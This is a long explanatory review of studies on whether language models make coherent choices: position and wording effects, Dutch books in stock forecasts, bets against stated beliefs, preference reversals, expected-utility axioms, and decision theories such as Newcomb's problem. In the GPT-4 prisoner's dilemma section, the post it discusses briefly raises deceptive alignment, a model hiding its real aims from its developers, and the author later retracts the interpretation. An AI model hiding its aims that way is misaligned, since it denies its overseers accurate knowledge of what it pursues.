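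Whether a model favours the first or the second option can depend on what it is choosing between. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or fictional cities. Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time, but when offered two rewards, it tended to choose the second. GPT-5 Mini picked the first of two names 51% of the time and the first of two cities 39% of the time. A position effect measured on one kind of question therefore can't be used to correct answers to another kind.

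### Labels and extra options

Relabelling the options from a and b to x and y gives a chooser no reason to switch. Most of the 30 models almost always gave the same answer with either set of labels when the deadline coincided with the arrival of one of the rewards, at six months or ten years. Several were less consistent when the deadline was one to five years, where most model families were also most sensitive to the order of the options.

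Swapping two options labelled A and B changes both the position and the label of each, so it can't show which of the two matters. Buchanan and Foster also tried other, randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letters. Of the seven models whose scores the researchers could read directly, all but Gemma 4 favoured the first of two identical portfolios.

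The same models responded to payoffs in an orderly way. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices with a formula for the value of a portfolio:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. A chooser with a β of zero would consider only the expected return. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

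The difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model is predicted to favour. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 30%. The second has an expected return 4 points higher, but the bracketed term rises by 755, from 289 to 1,044. The second portfolio therefore scores higher under the formula only if β is below 4/755, or about 0.0053. The formula predicts that Qwen3-14B, with a β of 0.003, would favour the riskier portfolio, and that Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, would favour the safer one.

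Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher standard deviation than either of the other two. Someone who dislikes risk would never want it, so it should not affect their choice between the original pair. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The softmax formula satisfies the requirement as long as the scores stay the same, because the odds of A over B depend only on those two options' scores. But adding an option also adds text to the prompt, and the model computes every score again. If D is the change in the log-odds of A over B, Buchanan and Foster's measure of independence is:

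I = 2/(1 + e^|D|)

The score equals 1 when the odds don't change. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means a factor of about 15. A fifteenfold change could reduce how often a model chooses an option from 99% to 87%, so that it still favours that option, or from 60% to 9%, so that it favours the other one. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

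They also suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to extra options go together, but their scores provide little support for this. The correlation between the two measures across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all its probability on one of two identical portfolios but scored 0.80 for independence, while Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios nearly equally and scored 0.33.

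Training can reduce the position effect. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with chosen values of β. Both versions split their probability almost evenly between identical portfolios, which the original model had not quite done. The independence score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.80 in the more risk-averse one, so an extra option can still affect a model's choices after training has nearly removed the effect of position.

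### Describing the situation differently

Reframing a choice means changing how the prompt presents it without changing the payoffs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested eight framings of a choice between an earlier and a later reward. Some changed who was deciding, such as an individual, the head of a household or a committee. Others emphasised long-term thinking, tradeoffs or personal choice. The share of answers favouring the later reward differed by more than 20 percentage points between framings for some models, and hardly at all for others.

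A deadline rules out a reward that arrives too late, no matter who is choosing. Yet most models chose the reward that could arrive in time more often when the prompt mentioned a committee or emphasised tradeoffs, and less often when it emphasised personal choice. A model that had taken the deadline into account would have no reason to change its choice because of this wording.

The shifts that occurred without a deadline are harder to judge. If a user stresses long-term thinking, a model acting for that user has some reason to favour the later reward. A large shift in that case could mean that the model has no settled preference, or that it has one but follows what the user seems to want instead.

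### Instructions around the question

Instructions elsewhere in a prompt can change a model's answer to a question even when the question's wording stays the same. Jo, an independent researcher, tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model answered 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Instructions given to Sonnet 4.5 | Recommended driving |
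|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with structured reasoning | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with structured reasoning and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 of 20 |

Under the structured-reasoning instruction, the model had to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. People often use this format, known as STAR, to answer job interview questions. The instruction raised the success rate to 85%, although with only 20 runs the exact 95% confidence interval extends from 62% to 97%.

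According to Jo, structured reasoning helped because the model had to write down the task before recommending anything. It described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Without structured reasoning, the model usually recommended walking even when it was given facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway.

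In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same ten-line prompt worked even better on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 20 runs and then in all 100 runs of a repeat test. When Jo placed the reasoning instruction inside a prompt of more than 60 lines for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, success fell to 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so the study can't show how much the reasoning instruction helped that model.

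Jo argues that the longer prompt, with instructions such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

The counts only partly support this explanation. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those counted as recommending driving. The other five identified the requirement without clearly acting on it. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned the requirement, so the model can't have worked it out too late.

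The longer prompt also asked for an answer of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for a four-part analysis, and told the model to act as a job candidate. Any of these differences might have caused the failures. Jo didn't test prompts of intermediate length or move the reasoning instruction to another part of the prompt.

Both studies have the same author and test models from one company on the same question. Neither includes a version in which the car can stay at home, so they can't measure selectivity. They do show that an instruction can work by itself but fail inside a longer prompt.

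### Answer format and written reasoning

The required answer format can prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. Jo cites *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that strict output formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. One suggested cause is that a form with fixed fields may require the answer before the explanation. Changing the answer format had little effect on three of the four recent models in the token gamble, where a short calculation is enough.

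Someone with a settled preference could explain a choice before or after making it and still choose the same way. Writing out the reasons might reveal a mistake that makes it sensible to change the answer, but the reasons should support whichever answer is given.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used a psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between an immediate sum and a larger later one. For each choice, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the point where the model changed its answer. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, they found such a point for 26 of the 27 choices. When it wrote its reasoning first, they found one for only 10, because the model kept choosing the immediate sum.

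The model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, for instance, explaining that it could use the money immediately. When the later sum was $85, it had also mentioned possible inflation, which would have to be extraordinary to matter within a week. Written reasoning had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, raising the number of switching points from 8 to 12.

Sometimes a model reasoned in favor of one option and then chose the other, as in the earlier choice between $14 now and $280 in 19 days. In another case, Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin-dependent patient, had to choose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, it argued for the $47 and chose it. At $925, it gave nearly the same argument but answered "later".

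In such cases, the written reasons don't explain the choice. If the two answers were nearly tied, a random draw could have caused the switch at $925. These examples come from two small models and are separate from the tests on 30 models, so they aren't evidence that larger models contradict themselves in the same way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't report how often such contradictions occurred.

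### Does wording matter more than the choice of model?

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) concluded that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. They tested nine models with published weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the main experiment, a model read a description of a traveller and a list of 300 US airports, then wrote down how likely the traveller was to choose each airport as a destination.

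They compared these estimates using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ.

| What changed | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Size of the Llama model | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Size of the Mistral model | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Size of the Qwen model | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Regional or hub airport | 0.31 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
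| Including a description of the traveller or not | 0.13 |

The conclusion depends mainly on the Llama models. Changing the size of a Qwen or Mistral model had about the same effect as changing the prompt. The Llama figures are averages over 20 travellers, whereas the Qwen and Mistral figures come from a single prompt. On a single prompt, the divergence between Llama models was also lower, at 0.17 to 0.33. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly distinguish the difference between the two larger Llama models from the largest prompt effects.

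Most of these prompt changes alter the content of the request, not just its wording. A young traveller and an old one may well want to go to different places, so a model that gave them the same destinations would be ignoring relevant information. Huang and colleagues separately tested five paraphrases of the prompt and 15 random orders of the airport list. Their summary measures, such as how many destinations received a meaningful probability, varied by only about 10% on average. Chicago's O'Hare airport stayed in the top five in every order.

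This is better evidence that wording can have little effect. However, the models were estimating what a traveller would choose, and spreading their estimates over many airports. A forced choice between two nearly tied options is more sensitive to wording than estimates like these.

Blumer and colleagues tested how rewording a question affects forced choices. They had a language model repeatedly paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" to produce 50 versions, and adapted these for numbers and fictional cities. For each kind of item, five models each compared about 200 pairs in both orders and with all 50 wordings, which makes about 20,000 comparisons per model.

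Several preferences persisted when the researchers averaged over all the wordings. Each model chose the larger of two numbers in 70% to 79% of comparisons. When comparing two names, each model chose the one more popular among babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75% of cases. The models came from four developers and still shared these tendencies, so changing the model doesn't always produce very different preferences.

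But wording does have a real effect, which the averages hide. Blumer and colleagues examined 21 preferences in Gemini 2.5 Flash, such as those for larger numbers or for names beginning with a vowel. All 21 varied between wordings by more than chance would explain. With 400 comparisons per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points, though the limit is higher for preferences that apply to only some of the pairs. Some wordings weakened or even reversed a preference. Preferences among numbers were more sensitive to wording than those among names or cities.

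A model can therefore have a real average tendency that a single prompt misrepresents. To measure that average, a researcher needs to test more wordings, not just repeat the same one.

### When the new wording asks a different question

One of Blumer and colleagues' 50 versions of the question was "which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first alphabetically, which is sensible because the question could be about sorting. Someone who preferred Zoe to Anna might still put Anna first on a list, so this answer is weak evidence of which name the model prefers.

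Other differences are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" seems to mean the same as the original question, but it sometimes produced unusual results too. The model also tended to choose the first option more often when the prompt was a command than when it was a question. Neither difference in wording gives the model a reason to change its choice.

A model can also be at fault for not changing its choice when the options change. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, raising the later reward from $100,000 to $300,000 increased the annual return on waiting from about 18.5% to 33%. Without a deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later reward 62.5% of the time at the lower amount and every time at the higher one. We would expect this from a model whose preferences depend on the size of the reward. A model that always chose the second option would have been more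 consistent across the amounts only because it ignored them.

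## When answers to related questions contradict each other

A 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of staying dry can each be sensible forecasts, but nobody can sensibly make both at once, because the chances add up to 110%. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two numbers, and users rarely make such comparisons when a chat model gives its answers in separate conversations.

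This is a failure of coherence, and repeating each question may not reveal it.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and dry weather a probability of 0.5. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains should then be worth $0.60 to the model, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry should be worth $0.50. If the model buys both at those prices, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses $0.10 whatever the weather.

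A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, someone could buy both tickets from the model for 0.90 and collect 1.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits all of them. Looking for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of the set's coherence, and it doesn't require knowing what happened. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by 150% tomorrow.

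Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the test to 15 models. They showed each model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1". For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

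In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to it falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to it falling between −1 and 1. The third probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. If the model traded bets that pay 1 at these probabilities, someone could buy the first two from it, sell it the third, and gain 0.0334 whatever the stock did.

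With 14 probabilities there are too many possible combinations of bets to check by hand. Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program, a standard method of optimisation, to find the one with the largest guaranteed profit:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the amount staked on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The program finds the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. In the example above, the program puts a third of the total stake on each of the three bets, for a profit of 0.0111.

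The result also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the rain example, the profit is 0.05 per unit staked. Lowering each probability by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, would remove the contradiction.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of about 0.2% of the stake. The profit was at least 1% in 6 of its 100 cases, and rounding could have produced at most 0.005%. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 19.9%. Making its answers coherent would have meant changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. The other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fell in between. Each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking might change if they all reasoned to a similar extent.

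The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of forecasts, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

### What made the forecasts less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections, for example when they covered two stocks or several days. The answers also became less coherent when the prompt named the company or included a news headline about it.

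Most of the irrelevant remarks tested had the same effect, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Some remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from remarks in which a user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling may increase incoherence by pulling the probabilities of an event and its opposite both towards 70%, so that they add up to more than 100%.

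Random sampling explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. The model gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so averaging over the runs helped only slightly.

The model's forecasts were incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked for each of the 14 probabilities separately, but the incoherence almost disappeared when they asked for all 14 in one prompt. Most users, though, would ask only the question they were interested in.

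### Betting against a stated belief

A Dutch book costs a model money only if the model bets at the odds it states. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often bet in the opposite direction from the one their stated probabilities imply. The researchers obtained probabilities from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for unresolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told each model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

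If a model gives an event a 40% chance and the market gives it 55%, the model should bet against the event. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its own probability favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so a general inability to bet doesn't explain the contradictions. Randomness doesn't explain them either, because the models mostly bet on the same side whether the prompt told them to maximise their average winnings or to use a more cautious rule.

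The market's probability is evidence, so a model could reasonably change its estimate after seeing it. If the market is at 55%, a model that started at 40% might move to 50%. Its estimate would still be below the market's, so it should make a smaller bet on the same side.

The wording of the prompt is a better defence of the models. It stressed that the market was fair, which could mean that the market's probability was correct and neither side had an advantage. But it also told models to bet in line with their beliefs, so the instructions were mixed.

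One of the two ways Pal and colleagues measured beliefs also has a problem. They asked for a one-letter answer, T or F, and treated the probability of T as the model's belief that the event would happen. But a model that considers an event 60% likely might answer T almost every time, because T is the better guess. Their other method, asking for the probability directly, avoids this problem but also produced many bets on the wrong side.

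The models were also poor at revising their probabilities. Pal and colleagues gave them part of a patient's medical record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one implied by the model's own earlier estimates under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 33 to 50 points for the others. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer, based on the full record, predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

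### Could the stated probabilities be the ones behind the choice?

Judging whether a model's bet fits its belief requires knowing what the model is trying to achieve. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease might reasonably diagnose it or not, depending on how bad a missed diagnosis or a false one would be. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, designed tests that work whatever the model's goals are.

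The study used four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

The first test checks whether a model's choices depend on information missing from its stated probability. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and some of them turn out to have it. If the model's decisions are based on a belief of 30%, it should diagnose heart disease equally often in the patients who have it and those who don't. If it diagnoses the sick patients more often, its choices must depend on evidence that its stated probability doesn't reflect.

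All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though many of the failures were mild. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of each failure by checking how much better they could predict a model's choice if they knew the patient's true condition as well as the probability the model stated. Knowing the condition improved the predictions by under 1% in some cases and by about 23% in the worst, DeepSeek R1 on fever. Stated probabilities can therefore be a useful guide to a model's choices without fully explaining them.

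The second test checks whether a model is more likely to choose a diagnosis when its stated probability is higher. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations on any task, while Llama 4 Scout violated this rule in half the yes-or-no comparisons on diabetes. Most other violations involved the option to defer. Those violations are harder to interpret because the test assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which often failed in the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied.

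Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities agreed with each other. A patient's overall probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of some further fact about the patient, weighted by how likely each value is. All the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical model. Those whose choices best fitted their probabilities were no more consistent than the others, so a model can act in line with its probabilities even when they contradict each other.

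Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model has beliefs. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a program that reported random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first one.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Answers can also conflict when the prompt states every probability. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a safe gamble over a risky one but asked a higher price to sell the risky one, a pattern known as preference reversal.

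For example, a safer gamble might offer an 80% chance of $10 and a riskier one a 25% chance of $32. Each has an expected value of $8. Either choice is reasonable, and so is a price a little above or below $8. But someone who chooses the safer gamble, then asks $7 to sell it and $9 to sell the riskier one, has ranked the two gambles in opposite orders.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used 28 pairs of gambles with similar expected values and eight more pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. In separate sessions, each model chose between the two gambles, priced the safer one and priced the riskier one. One prompt format gave probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and the third described the gambles as something the model owned. Each model received every prompt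 ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, for a total of 25,920 calls.

Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and q the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counting as half. The rate of inconsistency is:

I = c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q

The first term is the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher. The second is the opposite reversal. If c is 0.8 and q is 0.35, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

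A high rate of inconsistency doesn't prove that the choices and prices conflict. A model that ranked the gambles at random each time would have a c and a q of 0.5, and so a rate of 50%. The difference between c and q is more informative, because the rate can't fall below it however the answers are paired. In the example, the difference is 0.45.

The table gives the average results for the prompts with decimals.

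| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that randomness can't explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the inconsistency was in the classic direction, as in people. More reasoning reduced it in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. But total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points and the minimum by only 7.1, which suggests that reasoning did more to make the answers repeatable than to make choices and prices agree.

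The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble dominated the other, so they could compare gambles in general. Their answers conflicted when one gamble had the better odds and the other had the larger prize. One explanation, taken from research on people, is that choosing between gambles draws attention to the odds, while pricing them draws attention to the prize, because prices and prizes are both in dollars. Models might also have learned the pattern from texts about preference reversals. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

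The scoring may exaggerate the problem. The analysis treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, and it counted each tie as half a reversal whichever gamble the model chose. A risk-neutral model could price both gambles in the invented pair at $8 and choose the safer one to break the tie. Its answers wouldn't conflict, but it would score 50%, all counted as inconsistency that randomness can't explain. Newer models are often close to risk neutral, so the number of ties affects how seriously to take the result.

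### Does predicting the next word make contradictions inevitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of further training will remove such contradictions, because they follow from how language models produce answers. Suppose two events, A and B, can't both happen, and a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about their chances.

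| Hypothesis | Confidence | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer, as it should at temperature zero. Its answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, because hypothesis 1 has the most support. But its answer for "A or B" is 30%, because hypotheses 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together have 60% of the model's confidence.

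If each ticket pays $100, the model will pay a total of $70 for tickets on A and B, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. It must pass any payout from the first two tickets to the holder of the third, so it is certain to lose $40.

A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by taking a weighted average of the possible answers. This gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two. Goldstein argues that choosing the most likely answer differs from averaging over the possible ones. Drawing answers at random doesn't help, because it adds contradictions between runs.

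The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose a model gives 40% of its confidence to the ranking A, B, C, and 20% each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, with 60% confidence each time. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with, an arrangement philosophers call a money pump.

The argument depends on conditions that its title leaves out. The model's confidence has to be spread over several hypotheses, none with a majority, and those hypotheses have to agree on some answers and disagree on others in a particular pattern. The model's word probabilities also have to reflect one consistent view of the events, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, even though its answers don't. He accepts that a model can avoid contradictions within a single conversation, where it can take its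 earlier answers into account. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence when it gave all 14 stock forecasts together fits this exception.

Uncertainty about the next word isn't enough to produce a cycle. If A, B and C each kept the same score in every comparison, a model that always chose the option with the higher score could never choose A over B, B over C and C over A. After correcting for the order of the options, Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in most models' rankings of portfolios.

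Models are less consistent in moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of scenarios each, varying how serious the scenarios were and the order in which they appeared. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12. Models followed their ranking decisively, with choice rates of at least 90%, in only 8 of the 60 sets.

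### Models that calculate before they answer

Goldstein's argument is weakest for models that write out a calculation before answering. After a model has written "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", the best prediction for the next word is "21". Predicting words doesn't prevent a model from averaging its hypotheses this way and reporting the result.

Goldstein considers whether a model might be certain of its answers to questions about probability. He replies that training discourages extreme confidence because the texts a model learns from vary. This is plausible for an answer that comes immediately after a question, but much less so for the last line of a calculation, where the texts mostly have the same result.

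Even a model that calculates its answers can contradict itself, because it may start from different numbers in different sessions. This can happen with stock forecasts, where the model has to choose how much weight to give past returns, but not with the bet on 20 tokens, where the prompt supplies every number.

The stock forecasts also suggest that incoherence can have a different cause from the one Goldstein describes. With the confidence levels in his example, a model that drew its answers at random would give the same answer about A five times in a row only 1.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer five times in a row on 95% of its questions. Its confidence was rarely spread out as his argument requires, yet its forecasts were still incoherent. It more likely reached fixed but incompatible answers to different questions, and so lacked the consistent underlying view that Goldstein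 assumes.

### The rules behind expected utility

Cycles and preference reversals break the rules behind expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who follows four rules, or axioms, chooses as if maximising expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent |
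| Transitivity | A chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the chooser prefers |

People who make the choices in the Allais paradox violate the independence axiom. The continuity axiom rules out treating an outcome as so terrible that one would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for a modest gain.

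*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several families and of several sizes follow the axioms more closely when they reason first. The researchers argue that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements and shouldn't stand in for economic decision-makers. Telling a model to feel an emotion modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms.

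As with the token bet, better compliance with the four axioms may show only that the models were calculating. With reasoning switched on, they tended to maximise expected value, which satisfies all four when the probabilities are known. Some of the tests also gave the model an explicit goal.

The names of the axioms can also be misleading. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness index" measures how much probability a model puts on the options it was offered, instead of on other words, so a model that answered "B" to every question would get a perfect score.

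### How the choice of test affects the verdict

Whether a model counts as coherent depends partly on which rules the researcher checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on two rules of probability. The first is that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in English, and the other two models broke it in 5% and 10% of cases. The second is that probabilities should move in the right direction as the size of a cause increases. All five models broke this rule in 28% to 33% of cases.

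*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends tests that check everything a theory implies about the collected answers, as the search for Dutch books does. Even then, a model can pass because the questions gave it few chances to contradict itself. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided a budget between two goods at various prices. To be consistent, if it bought one bundle when it could have afforded another, it shouldn't have bought the second when the first was cheaper. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1, better than people in similar experiments. With more goods and more budgets, it might do worse.

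Researchers also have to decide which theory to judge a model's choices by. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds. As the Ellsberg paradox showed, the standard version of expected utility theory for unknown odds doesn't allow this preference, but more permissive theories do. Andrews suggests that some people might even want an AI system to be cautious when it doesn't know the odds.

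It isn't always clear which answers should agree. Andrews would count contradictory answers to two paraphrases of a question as a violation, but not necessarily contradictory answers given in different roles, because the roles can justify different choices. For example, a model might be told to act as a cautious pension manager and then as a keen gambler. He therefore recommends keeping the role fixed throughout a test, but the choice of role can also affect the result. In a study by Wen that Andrews cites, giving a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its spending choices considerably less consistent.

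## Reading a decision theory off a few conversations

In expected utility theory, a chooser weights each outcome by its probability. But philosophers disagree about which probability to use when a choice is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Several people have tried to find out which view language models follow, often by asking each model only one or two questions.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you an open box and a closed box. You can take only the closed box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to one-box, and nothing if it expected you to two-box. The predictor filled the boxes before you arrived.

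Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what a choice brings about. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so you always get $1,000 more by taking both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead uses the probability of each outcome given that you make the choice. If the predictor is right with probability r, the average payoffs are:

One box: r × $1,000,000

Two boxes: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000

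One-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, r, is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing averages $11,000.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is also a Newcomb problem. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. CDT recommends defecting, while EDT recommends cooperating if the other player is likely enough to make the same choice.

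Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best, given that an accurate predictor or a copy of you relies on the same procedure. FDT also recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a copy. Some writers call EDT, FDT and similar theories "acausal" because these theories take account of non-causal connections.

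### GPT-4 and the unlabelled prisoner's dilemma

*GPT-4 aligning with acasual decision theory when instructed to play games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to identify GPT-4's decision theory. The author gave GPT-4 a table of payoffs without naming the game. GPT-4 was the first player and chose between A and B. The second player, another instance of GPT-4 in a separate conversation, would choose between X and Y.

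| | First player picks A | First player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Second player picks X | 4, 4 | 6, 1 |
| Second player picks Y | 1, 6 | 3, 3 |

The author meant the first number in each cell to be the first player's payoff and the second to be the second player's. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which A and X are the cooperative choices.

GPT-4 chose A, but its analysis used the wrong numbers. When the author pointed this out, it switched to B while claiming that 1 is greater than 3. After another correction it kept B, though its analysis was still wrong. In a new conversation with the same prompt, it chose A again and claimed that the game had two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can gain by switching alone. It counted A and X as one of them, which is wrong because the first player could switch to B and get 6 instead of 4.

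The author then changed the first player's payoff for B and Y from 3 to 6, so that B was the right choice under both causal and acausal theories. GPT-4 chose B and analysed the game correctly. The author inferred that GPT-4 might be following an acausal theory while explaining its choices in causal terms, and also raised the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

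One more run replaced the second player with a human, and GPT-4 chose A again. The author counted this as evidence against CDT, but also wrote that choosing B would have suggested that GPT-4 thought it couldn't coordinate acausally with a human. So neither answer could have counted against the acausal explanation.

A reader then noticed a typo in every prompt that made the first number the payoff for both players. The author corrected it, found that GPT-4 seemed to always defect, and added a note that the model probably followed CDT after all.

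### What the table supports

The typo changes the game, but not the first player's better option. The table below shows each player's better option under three readings. Under each reading, that option is better whatever the other player does.

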